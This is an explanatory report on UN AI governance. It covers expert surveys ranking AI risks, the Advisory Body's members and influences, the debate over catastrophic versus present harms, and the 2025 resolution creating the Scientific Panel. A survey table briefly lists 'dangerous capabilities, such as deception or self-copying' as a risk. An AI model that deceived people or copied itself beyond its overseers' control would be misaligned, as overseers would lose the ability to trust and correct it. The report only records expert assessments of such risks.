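The experts also rated their concern without separately estimating how likely each harm was and how bad it would be. Suppose that biased hiring software is certain to do 10 units of damage every 18 months. A runaway AI agent would do 1,000 units, but the chance of one in the next 18 months is 0.5 per cent, so its expected damage is 5 units and hiring bias ranks higher on that measure.

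Over a longer horizon of 15 years, or ten periods of 18 months, hiring bias does 100 units of damage. If the chance of a runaway agent stays at 0.5 per cent per period, the chance of at least one is about 5 per cent and the expected damage is about 49 units, so hiring bias still ranks first. But if agents become more capable and the chance averages 2 per cent per period, the chance of at least one rises to about 18 per cent and the expected damage to about 183 units, which puts the runaway agent first.

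These numbers are invented, but they show that a longer horizon changes the ranking only if the rare harm becomes more likely over time. Severity can change it too. If the runaway agent did 3,000 units of damage, it would rank first even over 18 months. An expert's concern score of 3 out of 5 doesn't show which of these assumptions the expert made.

Real surveys show a similar effect. Each year, the World Economic Forum asks leaders and experts from business, government and academia about 33 global risks. Arab News' *Geoeconomic confrontation tops global risks in 2026* (2026) reports that the more than 1,300 people in the Forum's latest survey ranked the adverse outcomes of AI 30th over two years and fifth over ten, the largest rise of any risk. They ranked misinformation and disinformation second over two years and fourth over ten, so a longer horizon can move one risk up the ranking without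 moving the other far down.

Experts have given starker answers when asked about the whole century. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts attributed roughly two-thirds of all global catastrophic risk this century to AI, assuming its capabilities advance rapidly.

### A newer survey with better questions and fewer regions

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) addressed several of these problems in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. Between September and November 2025, they surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks over the next five years. For each risk in their own field, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for instance, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. The study had three rounds, and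 after each of the first two, the experts saw one another's anonymous ratings and reasons and could revise their own ratings.

Assuming that governments and companies take no extra precautions, the five most severe risks were:

| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception or self-copying | 3.49 | 21.5% |
| Competition between AI developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% |
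| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| Concentration of power and unfair distribution of benefits | 3.47 | 18.0% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% |

Information and inequality still rank near the top, as they did in the Pulse Check, but dangers from highly capable systems now rank there too. The top five risks have almost equal severity scores, so their order means little. They differ more in their chance of catastrophe. False information is likely to do substantial harm, but dangerous capabilities are more likely to lead to very bad outcomes.

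The study also shows that the same experts can rank risks differently by concern and by severity. When Saeri and colleagues asked them to pick the three risks that worried them most, overreliance on AI and its unsafe use came eighth out of 24, but it came 20th by estimated severity. An 18-month concern score may therefore be a poor guide to how much damage the same people expect.

The different ranking can't be attributed to the longer horizon alone, because the list of risks, the experts and the date had also changed. The probabilities may also be too high. Some experts volunteered, and people who choose to answer surveys on AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues. The experts also rated only risks they specialised in. A loss of $100 billion is a much lower threshold than a million deaths, so two experts could both call an outcome catastrophic while imagining very different events.

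The newer study is weaker than the UN's poll, the Pulse Check, on regional differences. Of the 211 experts whose region appears in the study's results, 79 per cent were from Europe or North America, while only three experts were from Latin America and the Caribbean and two were from Africa. That is too few to test whether African experts worry more about loss of control. The Pulse Check asked cruder questions but had more than 60 African respondents.

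### Deep dives, submissions and the opportunity scan

The poll was one of several sources. According to the United Nations, the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI engaged more than 2,000 experts and others over five months, then produced its final report in under three. More than 500 experts took part in "deep dives", sessions on particular subjects held from late March to late May 2024. The Advisory Body counts 18 sessions in the report's main text but lists 19 in an annex, on 15 subjects. Peace and security had three sessions, and agriculture and technical standards had two each. The other subjects were education, intellectual property, children, faith, open-source AI and the direction of technology, AI's impact on society, gender, data, the future of work, the environment, health, and human rights with the rule of law and democracy.

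No session was named for frontier safety or loss of control, though people may well have raised both in the sessions on security or open-source AI. The choice of subjects affected the final text. The session on children led to a full page on protecting them. The sessions on society led to two pages about social isolation, addictive personalised content and deepfakes, including a call for binding commitments where voluntary labels fall short. A session on loss of control might have produced something similar, and would at least have given the Advisory Body an expert discussion to accept or reject.

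Members of the advisory body met people who work on frontier AI. Between January and May 2024, they or their UN support staff visited Silicon Valley and Mila, the Montreal research institute that Yoshua Bengio founded, and attended a Royal Society workshop on international governance. They also held a session in Seoul in the week of the AI summit there. The members therefore had chances to hear concerns about catastrophic risk, although the topic had no formal place in the programme of deep dives.

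Of the 47 consultations listed, 15 are labelled Europe and seven North America, compared with three for Latin America and two for Africa. This is a little awkward given the complaint about the 118 absent countries. The labels understate African involvement, because the list puts a dialogue between the OECD and the African Union under Europe and labels several other meetings as global. Still, a researcher in Nairobi had fewer chances to attend in person than one in Brussels. Anyone could write in, and more than 150 organisations and 100 individuals did. According to slides by the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, these submissions came from 43 countries, fewer than a quarter of the UN's members.

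The last source was an opportunity scan, a second poll that asked only about AI's benefits. UN staff invited more than 1,000 people, and 121 experts from 38 countries replied. On a scale from 1 (no positive impact) to 5 (transformative impact), they rated AI's contribution to scientific discovery so far at 3.31 in richer countries. The 78 who knew poorer countries well rated it at 2.08 there. For economic activity, the scores were 3.00 and 2.17. Respondents expected both gaps to narrow over the next three years but not to close. They saw little benefit for reducing inequality, which they scored at 1.43 in richer countries and 1.37 in poorer ones.

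These answers support the Advisory Body's case for spreading AI's benefits, but they probably came too late to shape it. The scan closed on 21 August 2024, ten days before the deadline for the final report. The experts also looked three years ahead when considering AI's benefits but only 18 months ahead when considering its harms.

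## The experts on the Advisory Body

The Advisory Body's 39 members interpreted the survey and the consultations. Most worked for universities or governments, five worked for technology companies, and only a few had warned publicly about catastrophe. The two rapporteurs, who helped write up the group's conclusions, said afterwards that they cared most about spreading AI's benefits, which is consistent with the 2024 report. Tracing particular passages to individual members is much harder, because the Advisory Body published its text as a "majority consensus" without naming anyone who disagreed.

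### How the UN chose the members

UN staff invited nominations until the end of August 2023. Anyone could nominate a candidate, including governments and the candidates themselves. On its *Multistakeholder Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* page, the UN promised a group balanced by region, gender, age and discipline. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI counted more than 1,800 nominees from 128 countries in its slides, while the UN's later summary gave a figure of 2,000 nominations. The 39 members came from 33 countries and served in a personal capacity.

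The Secretary-General formally chose the members. Henshall (2023), in *What the U.N.'s AI Advisory Group Will Do*, reports that a senior UN official told reporters the selection was in practice made by the office of the Secretary-General's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, with input from UNESCO and other UN organisations. Gill, a former Indian disarmament ambassador, was one of the 39 members. His office also housed the Advisory Body's support staff and ran the Pulse Check, partly through its own contacts.

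This gave one office a lot of influence. It could affect who joined the group, what help members got and which outside experts they heard from, and governments had no vote on any of it. The best reply is that the group could only advise. Its co-chair, Carme Artigas, said at a press briefing recorded in the United Nations' *Office of the Secretary-General's Envoy on Technology* (2024) that the Secretary-General would decide which recommendations to take to governments. That answers the worry about the office's formal power better than the worry about its influence on the agenda, since governments then started from the group's seven ideas.

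The table groups the members by their main job on 26 October 2023, using the United Nations' *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Members* (2023).

| Main affiliation | Members | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Universities and research institutes | 15 | Virginia Dignum, Alondra Nelson, Marietje Schaake, Zeng Yi |
| Governments, parliaments and courts | 9 | Carme Artigas (Spain), Omar Al Olama (United Arab Emirates) |
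| Non-profit organisations and foundations | 6 | Abeba Birhane, Nighat Dad, Jaan Tallinn |
| Technology companies | 5 | James Manyika (Google), Natasha Crampton (Microsoft), Mira Murati (OpenAI), Hiroaki Kitano (Sony), Nazneen Rajani (Hugging Face) |
| Other | 4 | Ian Bremmer (the consultancy Eurasia Group), Amandeep Gill (UN) |

Some people fit more than one row. Latifa Al-Abdulkarim, for instance, sat in Saudi Arabia's Shura Council and taught computer science. Others changed jobs. Artigas left the Spanish government in 2023, so she was a former official for most of her time as co-chair. Rajani left Hugging Face to found her own AI company.

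The UN listed members by nationality, which makes the body look more balanced by country than a list by employer would. Manyika, Crampton, Murati and Rajani worked for American companies but appear under Zimbabwe, New Zealand, Albania and India, respectively. The three members listed under the United States were Bremmer, Nelson and Vilas Dhar, who runs a foundation.

Several members had built their careers working on present harms, according to the biographies in the United Nations' *Members of the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence*. Birhane audits AI training data sets. Dad runs a Pakistani organisation that works on privacy, free speech and online abuse of women. Nelson led the White House science office's work on the "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights", and Dignum led guidance on AI and children for the UN children's agency, UNICEF.

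Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, was the member most closely associated with catastrophic risk. He co-founded the Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the Future of Life Institute, and he funds other groups in the field. Zeng is harder to classify because he founded a Center for Long-term AI in China but also leads one network on AI for the SDGs and another on military AI and arms control.

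Zeng had also signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, as had Manyika, the Google executive who co-chaired the Advisory Body. It is therefore hard to infer a member's fears about AI from their employer.

### The argument that extinction talk is a distraction

In August 2024, three weeks before the report came out, Artigas told reporters in Geneva that people used to talk about fairness and biased algorithms. After the Bletchley summit, she said, the conversation moved to safety, as if nobody were worried about fairness any more. She added that her group was considering both short-term and long-term risks, although the report describes a near-term focus.

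Dignum recalled that she sometimes had to remind the group not to get caught up in the hype around AI (Olsson, 2024, *Umeå researcher in new UN report on AI*). She could have meant exaggerated promises as easily as exaggerated dangers. David Kaye, a law professor outside the group, wrote a review praising the interim report for resisting a debate that had presented AI too much as "science-fiction, civilization-ending tools".

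The full argument goes further than any of these remarks. Its central claim is that talk of extinction takes attention and power away from people whom AI is already harming, which could be true even if extinction is possible.

Governments have limited attention to give AI. If a government has ten AI specialists and six spend the year on danger thresholds for models that nobody in their country can build, only four are left to check the software that its police, banks and welfare offices already use. Those four are more likely to miss a faulty algorithm that stops someone's benefits.

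The argument about power is stronger. The people who know most about frontier models work for the companies that build them, so a government that fears those models will tend to ask the companies for advice. People refused a loan by a biased system know a great deal about that harm, but they are unlikely to be invited to a summit on superintelligence. Licensing and security rules meant to reduce the risk can make this imbalance worse, because the largest companies can most easily afford to comply. Companies also risk little by warning about a future machine, while admitting a fault in a current product may lead to a lawsuit.

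Birhane, in *AI for Good [Appearance?]*, attacked the 2025 AI for Good summit, held by the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. She accused the industry of widening inequity and "concentrating power and resources in the hands of few". Hours before she was due to give a keynote there, the organisers asked her to change her slides.

According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *AI for good, with caveats* (2025), the event's organisers wanted Birhane to remove mentions of Israel and Palestine, replace the word "genocide" with "war crimes" and drop a slide accusing Meta of illegally downloading data. She said she finally had to choose between removing everything that named companies and losing the talk. A published version of her post noted the ITU's response that all speakers were welcome to share their personal views. The dispute came after the Advisory Body had finished its work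 and did not concern extinction. If her account is right, it supports the narrower point that a UN event can protect companies from criticism over present harms.

### The case for acting early

People who take catastrophic risk seriously can accept nearly all of this and still think that governments should act early. A court can order a company to fix a biased hiring tool and compensate the people it rejected, but it could offer no comparable remedy after an engineered pandemic. Governments need years to agree on rules and train inspectors, so they can't prevent the first disaster if they wait for victims before they start. The Advisory Body accepted this reasoning when it warned that a response to a visible threat may come too late.

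A catastrophe would also badly hurt the people the distraction argument is meant to protect. If a cyberattack stopped electronic payments for two weeks, a family with savings might manage, but a street trader might be unable to buy food. Countries with few security experts would suffer most, and their governments have the least influence over AI companies. Anyone who objects to the unequal effects of biased software therefore also has a reason to care about very large harms.

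Many of the remedies for present harms and catastrophic risk overlap. The Advisory Body complained that decision makers aren't held accountable for using systems they don't understand. Compulsory incident reports, outside testing and legal liability could help both a person refused a loan and people worried about losing control of a powerful system.

Attention to AI governance can also grow. Artigas said that before 2023 there had been about three international initiatives a year on AI governance, followed by six in 2023 and seven in the first half of 2024. The rise coincided with the surge of interest in safety, though her figures don't show how much of the extra work dealt with bias or surveillance. The women's answers in the Pulse Check suggest that the same people can worry about both discrimination and autonomous AI.

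The accusation that talk of extinction serves AI companies fits some proposals better than others. Tallinn discussed pausing giant AI experiments in an episode of the Future of Life Institute's *Special* podcast, and a pause would be very expensive for the companies running them. But he also invests in AI companies and used to be an investor director of DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory.

### Where the two sides part

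Both sides could support a public body that tests powerful models before release. They are more likely to disagree about remedies that leave control with a few organisations.

If tests suggested that an open model could help someone make a dangerous pathogen, keeping the next version closed would make misuse harder, but it would also let one company decide who may use the model and on what terms. Someone who thinks concentrated power is the main problem would see this remedy as adding to the harm, while someone who fears a pandemic might accept it.

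Which of them is right depends on how likely the pandemic is and how much keeping the model closed would reduce the danger. There are no past cases to settle this. The two sides also disagree about the burden of proof. One wants evidence of danger before governments give companies more control, and the other wants evidence of safety before companies release the model.

How the government with ten specialists should assign them also depends on how soon uncontrollable AI might arrive. If it is thirty years away, the government can reasonably put most of them on welfare software for now. If it is five years away, some of them need to start on frontier models at once, even though this leaves less help for people with urgent complaints.

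The distraction argument is most convincing against companies' warnings about extinction that would not require those companies to do anything. It is much weaker against compulsory outside testing. It also implies that people already harmed should benefit when experts talk less about extinction, but in its 2024 report the Advisory Body dropped most of its language about existential threats without proposing a new way for victims to get redress.

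### Who influenced the text

The four most visible members were the co-chairs, Artigas and Manyika, and the rapporteurs, Bremmer and Schaake, who all sat on the Executive Committee. Artigas compared her role to a referee's and said it had not been easy. The members wrote in the conclusion to the 2024 report that they had sometimes hesitated between what seemed feasible and "lofty ambition", and had resolved to pursue both.

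The rapporteurs, Bremmer and Schaake, wrote in an October 2024 Taipei Times article that they were "most enthusiastic" about ensuring that AI benefits everyone. They thought AI was a rare global issue on which all sides could gain, unlike climate change, where cutting emissions can hurt powerful interests. They called AI safety a global public good but did not discuss loss of control. These priorities closely match the balance of the final recommendations, though this doesn't prove that the two rapporteurs were responsible for that balance.

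The World's *UN might soon have an intergovernmental panel on AI* (2024) gives the most direct credit to one person, describing Bremmer as the rapporteur "who wrote the proposal" for the scientific panel. The description comes from a broadcaster's short introduction to an interview and does not specify how much other members contributed.

In an interview given while the Advisory Body was still working, Schaake said that in meetings she had stressed the UN Charter, human rights and the experiences of people in the global South (Schaake, 2024). All three became prominent in the final text. But people who commented on the interim report also strongly supported the Charter and human rights, so the text might have turned out the same without her.

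For most other passages, there are only suggestive connections:

- **Children:** Dignum's work for UNICEF makes her a plausible source for the page on protecting children, but the Advisory Body also held an expert session on the subject.
- **Weapons:** The firm language on autonomous weapons could have come from Gill, from Zeng or from Jimena Viveros, a Mexican legal adviser who was writing a doctoral thesis on such weapons.
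- **Extinction:** The Advisory Body cited the Center for AI Safety's statement in a footnote, and Tallinn was on that organisation's board, according to SCAI's *Jaan TALLINN* (2023). He may have suggested it, but the statement was famous enough for any member to do so.
- **Ethics:** Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem, a South African philosopher, led the group that drafted UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, and Zeng and Al-Abdulkarim also served on it. UNESCO had a say in choosing the Advisory Body, which makes its influence on the membership easier to establish than its influence on the text.

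Guterres and Gill had set a direction before the members first met. When Guterres announced the group, he set aside "doomsday scenarios" and spoke about damage to trust, social cohesion and democracy. Gill told Henshall that the group's advice could guide the design of a new agency if governments had the political will by the following autumn. The members later decided that governments had little interest in one. Their interim report went beyond Guterres's original emphasis by including a possible existential threat, but the final version was closer to it.

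The terms of reference probably also influenced what members focused on. They told members to avoid duplicating existing forums and to respect "national, regional, and industry prerogatives" in governing AI. Since the Bletchley process already dealt with frontier models, members had an official reason to concentrate on something else. No member has given this as the reason for their focus in a published account.

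Outside experts had documented ways to comment, but their influence is hard to show. The Royal Society in London co-hosted a workshop in February 2024 to suggest improvements to the interim report. Wendy Hall, a member of the Advisory Body, chaired it and Gill opened it. The same month, Kaye complained that the interim report never mentioned the UN's human rights office. The final version said that office could lend staff to the new AI office. His criticism may have prompted the change, although other people may have made the same point.

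### Companies and donors

At the August 2024 briefing, a journalist asked whether technology companies had too much say in the Advisory Body. Artigas said companies were not over-represented and that academics and non-governmental organisations provided a strong counterweight. Seydina Moussa Ndiaye, a member from Senegal, thought a group meant to include everyone needed companies as well as the global South.

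The membership figures support them, since only five of the 39 members worked for technology companies, though one of the five was co-chair. The members with Guterres when he met the press in Davos were Gill, Manyika, Kitano, Bremmer and Al Olama, with Schaake expected to join, according to the United Nations' *Secretary-General's joint press encounter with members of the UN High-level Advisory Body*. Gill's office also gave the chief executives of Google and OpenAI places on the programme around the UN's Summit of the Future in September 2024.

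In 2023, the UN official who briefed reporters was asked about conflicts of interest and replied that "impartiality will come about organically" from mixing people with different interests. This may work when everyone has the same facts, but it works less well if only a company's staff know what its unreleased models can do.

The final text doesn't read like a company document, since the members wrote that the concentration of decision-making in the AI sector "cannot be justified". Rajani, by then running her own AI company, published an article about the findings headlined "AI development is being hijacked by Big Tech and rich nations". Schaake has said in an interview with Albergotti that she opposes "unchecked corporate power" in technology.

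Companies could still be comfortable with the recommendations, because none would restrict them. Kaye asked what "interoperable" rules, meaning rules that work together across borders, would do besides make life more predictable for multinational companies. The Advisory Body kept interoperability as a goal, but the member who argued publicly for aligning regulations was Artigas, a former government official. Company influence could explain the mild recommendations, but caution among governments would explain them equally well.

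The Advisory Body depended on voluntary donations. It thanked the European Union, the organisation of French-speaking countries, the philanthropic Omidyar Network Fund and 11 governments: the Czech Republic, Finland, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, Switzerland, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. It did not give the amounts. No AI company is on the list, nor are the governments of the United States and China.

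Every donor government except the Czech Republic had at least one national among the members. This is weak evidence of influence, because rich countries with an interest in AI were likely both to nominate strong candidates and to offer money. The members' most concrete proposals would have helped poorer countries, so there is little sign that the donors, all wealthy, steered the group towards their own immediate interests.

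The complaint about companies came up again in 2026, when the ITU announced a separate AI for Good commission that Common Dreams described as "full of Big Tech executives". Manyika is a member. An article in Tech Policy Press the same year argued that a global AI fund could give poorer countries more access to AI and still leave them dependent on the companies that control the infrastructure. The same problem applies to the Advisory Body's approach, since a fund that spends its money on those companies' services could spread AI more widely while adding to their power.

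## The 2025 resolution and the appointment of the Panel

Governments carried out two of the Advisory Body's seven recommendations, the Panel and the Dialogue, more or less as written. They gave the Dialogue an explicit development purpose. After arguing for eight months over how much control they should have over the scientists, they left the Panel's agenda largely to its 40 members.

### What governments kept

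Member states adopted the Global Digital Compact three days after the 2024 report came out and committed in it to creating both bodies. They did less with the other five recommendations. They asked existing standards organisations to cooperate on AI instead of setting up an exchange, and they passed data rules to a working group under the UN's commission on science and technology. For training and computing power, they relied on partnerships and existing UN programmes. The Advisory Body had wanted a fund, but member states asked the Secretary-General for voluntary financing options instead. The technology envoy's office became the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which handles AI along with other digital policy, and the small AI office was never set up as a separate body.

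Governments also trimmed the two proposals they kept. The Advisory Body wanted the dialogue to meet twice a year, but the UN General Assembly settled on one annual meeting of up to two days, held alongside other UN events. It also dropped the quarterly digests on how AI could serve the SDGs and let the Panel write thematic briefs on whatever it considers necessary. The digests were the part of the original design that tilted the Panel towards development, so its mandate is now more neutral than the Advisory Body intended.

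### Eight months of argument over control

The UN ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain, Maritza Chan Valverde and Héctor Gómez Hernández, led the talks, which began in January 2025. The G77 wanted governments to have a strong role. Its *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2025), delivered that March, proposed a layered structure similar to the IPCC's: a plenary of government representatives, a bureau elected by member states, and working groups of independent scientists. The bloc rejected a separate committee to choose the experts, and it wanted both new bodies to keep their focus on sustainable development.

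Oweke, who negotiated for the G77 before moving to CFR, recalls in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that Western governments opposed any channel through which states might influence the experts. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggested a compromise, with a council of 40 member states alongside a committee of experts.

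In May the two ambassadors proposed their own compromise, which the civil society project CADE summarised in *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025). A committee of 20 would appoint the experts. Governments would nominate and elect half of its members, and the Secretary-General would appoint the other half. A new Plenary on AI, under the General Assembly, would meet twice a year to discuss and comment on the Panel's work.

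By June the draft no longer included the committee or the plenary. The Secretary-General would propose 40 names and the Assembly would appoint them. Rights groups disliked this version because it gave outsiders less say, and Global Partners Digital's *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025) called it "a clear regression". The G77 and China refused to support it because they wanted institutions that would give priority to helping developing countries write their own AI policies and laws. Civil society, universities and companies had little chance to influence the negotiations. They were invited twice in eight months, for a couple of hours each time, according to Rahimi-Midani's *UN Launches AI Panel and Dialogue, But Questions Linger* (2025).

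On 17 July Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025) sent governments what they called the final draft under a "silence procedure", which meant the text would count as agreed if no government objected by 1 p.m. the next day. At least one government presumably objected, because the resolution that governments adopted in August differs from that draft.

| Issue | June draft | July draft | Final text, August |
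|---|---|---|---|
| Government nominations | "Due consideration", along with other nominations | No mention | "Due consideration" |
| Conflicts of interest | Candidates encouraged to disclose them | Candidates must disclose them | Candidates must disclose them |
| Limits on membership | None | Two people per institution, no UN staff | Two people per nationality or institution, no UN staff |
| Gaps in AI capacity | Two words in a list of topics | A longer clause on computing power, skills and access | Same as July |
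| Agreement on AI governance | A chapter in the 2027 review of the Compact | A negotiated declaration | Consultations on "common understandings" |

The UN General Assembly's June draft contained little on development, and the G77 improved it considerably. The G77 gained a longer clause on capacity, and the final text restored a reference to governments' nominations that the July draft had left out. The G77 did not get the plenary or elected bureau it wanted. Western governments kept states out of the Panel's daily work. Everyone accepted compulsory disclosure, which was aimed mainly at the technology companies.

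The biggest loss for anyone who wanted rules was the declaration, a statement of priorities for AI governance that governments would have negotiated and other groups could have endorsed. CADE's *Fourth revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) describes the clause on it as the main change of substance in July. Six weeks later, governments had reduced it to consultations led by the co-chairs of the second Dialogue. The declaration would not have been binding either, but diplomats have to commit themselves to a negotiated text, which they don't have to do in a consultation.

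All 193 member states adopted the resolution without a vote on 26 August 2025. In its *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2025) for that day, the G77 called its flexibility "considerable" and put capacity-building first among the priorities it would not give up. Denmark, speaking for the European Union, stressed the Panel's scientific independence and the role groups outside government should play in the Dialogue. According to Rahimi-Midani, Iran said that the choice of experts "must remain firmly under the authority of Member States". China pointed to its action plan for AI governance and its proposal for a new international AI organisation.

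The United States could have forced a vote on the AI resolution but did not. At the same meeting, it demanded a vote on an unrelated text about the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, and cast the only vote against it, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. It was therefore willing to be the only country voting against a text that day, but not yet one on AI.

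### The mandate, clause by clause

Resolution 79/325 is four pages long. Most of its clauses are about procedure, but several show what governments wanted the two bodies to work on.

| Clause | What governments decided | Framing it reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Preamble | Both bodies deal only with non-military AI | None, but it narrows the scope for present harms and catastrophic risk |
| 1 | 40 experts write one report a year on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, and elect their own co-chairs | All three |
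| 2 | Candidates disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest | None |
| 3 | The Secretary-General's list balances regions and genders and draws on countries at different levels of technology | Development |
| 4 | The Dialogue helps AI contribute to the SDGs and close digital divides | Mainly development |
| 5 to 7 | The Dialogue meets once a year, with one co-chair from a developing country and one from a developed country | Development, in the choice of co-chairs |
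| 8 | Consultations seek common ground on priorities before the 2027 review of the Compact | Open |
| 9 | Both bodies inform the UN's work on AI capacity-building | Development |
| 10 and 11 | The UN supports both from existing resources, and donors may add to them | None |
| 12 | The Assembly may decide during the 2027 review whether to continue them | Open |

Clause 4 contains the clearest ranking. Governments gave the Dialogue two purposes, both from the development framing, and listed seven topics under them. Two of the topics, capacity gaps and open AI models, are also development concerns. Human rights fits the present-harms framing best, as does the accountability and human oversight of AI systems. The list also includes AI's wider social and economic effects and the compatibility of national rules, and discussion of either could go in any direction.

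The topic closest to catastrophic risk is "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI. The phrase could cover a model that helps terrorists make a virus, but it could equally cover a welfare system that loses people's records. Governments did not mention frontier AI, loss of control or danger thresholds. An ambassador could raise any of these at the Dialogue under safety or human oversight, but no clause clearly provides for it.

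The Panel's own mandate is much more open, since "opportunities, risks and impacts" leaves the experts to decide what matters most. Its main restriction is that reports must be relevant to policy without prescribing it. The G77 and the European Union soon wanted more guidance than their own resolution allows the Panel to give. At a briefing in June 2026, recorded in UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), the G77 asked whether the first report would contain "concrete and actionable recommendations", and the European Union asked what the Panel would do if its findings clearly pointed to a need for government action.

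### The military exclusion

The limit to non-military AI became broader and more explicit during the talks. In June it appeared only as a description of the Compact's scope. A later UN General Assembly draft stated that the resolution "does not touch the development or use" of AI for military purposes. By August, governments had extended the limit to everything the Panel and the Dialogue do.

The Panel therefore cannot assess state use of AI in armed conflict, which came second among the 14 harms in the Pulse Check. Global Partners Digital also warned that the limit might exclude systems with both civilian and military uses. For instance, an army and a police force may buy the same facial recognition software, and evidence of its errors in one setting matters for the other. The exclusion also divides catastrophic risk awkwardly. The Panel can presumably examine whether a chatbot would help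 a terrorist group make a biological weapon, but a government's use of the same model in a secret weapons programme seems to fall outside its remit.

The Advisory Body had backed concluding a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. Governments discuss these weapons in separate arms talks in Geneva, where they have argued for years over whether any rules should be legally binding. The United States and Russia have resisted a binding treaty.

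### How the UN chose 40 people

Candidates could apply, in English, from 25 September to 31 October 2025. The United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates* (2025) listed "Reliability, safety & alignment" as one of many desired fields of expertise, alongside others such as robotics, computer vision, agriculture, disinformation and international law. The post is unpaid and lasts three years, which probably favoured people with a secure university salary or an employer willing to give them the time.

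More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied for the 40 places, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. The ITU, UNESCO and the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies reviewed the applications, according to Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*. Guterres announced his 40 nominees on 4 February 2026, eight days before the vote. IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* quotes him as calling the Panel the first "fully independent scientific body" of its kind.

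Amandeep Gill's office had played a large part in choosing the Advisory Body, and governments tried to limit its role this time. CADE's *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* says the first draft named his office, the ITU and UNESCO as sources of staff for the Panel. Oweke writes that governments were unwilling to give the job to Gill's office and wanted to draw on the whole UN system, partly because UN agencies compete with one another for mandates and donations. Governments removed the three names from the resolution. But Gill and his office now coordinate the Panel's secretariat, which includes members from the ITU and UNESCO, so the first draft's arrangement has returned in practice. The UN responds that the secretariat does not direct the scientific work and that the Panel's findings need no UN approval.

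At the Assembly on 12 February, the United States asked for a recorded vote on the list. The Assembly approved it by 117 votes to two, with Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, so 72 of the 193 member states did not vote. America's allies in Europe and Asia supported the list along with China and Russia, according to the Associated Press's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026).

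Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to Andrei Neznamov, a Russian expert on AI ethics and regulation who is a managing director at the state-owned bank Sberbank. Because governments voted on all 40 names together, Ukraine could not reject him alone. This rule protects scientists whom a powerful government dislikes, but it also means that a government cannot vote against one candidate without refusing to endorse the other 39.

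### The American objection

A month after letting the resolution pass, the United States took a much harder line. Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, told the Security Council that his country "totally rejects" attempts by international bodies to impose global governance on AI, as Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook* reported. He also called existential risk an "ideological fixation", along with social equity and climate "catastrophism", according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* (2025). These remarks dismiss the main concern of the catastrophic-risk framing and much of the present-harms framing.

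Before the February vote, Lauren Lovelace, a counsellor at the US mission, told the Assembly that the United States opposed the Panel. She called it "a significant overreach of the U.N.'s mandate and competence" and said that AI governance "is not a matter for the U.N. to dictate". According to the United Nations record, she said the organisation should return to its "core missions" of peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not try to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. She said that Washington "will not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian governments might influence to promote "controlled surveillance societies". She also complained of "the non-transparent way" in which the UN had chosen the Panel's members.

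The first of these arguments fits the Panel badly, because the Panel cannot make rules, inspect a laboratory or even recommend a policy. It is hard to see what authority the United States would cede to it. A better version of the argument is that expert reports can help bring about regulation later, as the IPCC's reports did with climate agreements. American officials who think the resulting rules would be bad might reasonably want to stop that process early.

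The worry about authoritarian influence has some basis, since governments could put forward candidates and both China and Russia have nationals on the Panel. But Chinese and Russian nationals hold three of the 40 seats, and Americans hold two. The complaint about transparency is the hardest to dismiss. The UN published its criteria and the number of applicants, but its account of the selection does not explain why these 40 people were chosen over the other 2,560 or so.

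Washington had strategic reasons too. According to CSIS, the administration wants to set the world's AI standards by exporting American technology and sees international bodies as an obstacle. China's support for the UN is also self-interested. It gives Beijing a way to weaken American leadership and present itself as the ally of developing countries. At the February meeting, China urged the Panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue", which is also the G77's first priority.

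### Who is on the Panel

The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists 19 women and 21 men of 37 nationalities. The membership is partly balanced across the UN's regional groups.

| Regional group | Members of the Panel | Share of the Panel | Share of UN member states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 8 | 20% | 28% |
| Asia and the Pacific | 10 | 25% | 28% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 4 | 10% | 17% |
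| Eastern Europe | 3 | 7.5% | 12% |
| Western Europe and others | 15 | 37.5% | 15% |

The Western group's share of the Panel's seats is more than twice its share of the UN's membership. That may still be less than its share of the world's leading AI researchers, so people who would have chosen members on publications alone might find the Panel too regionally balanced.

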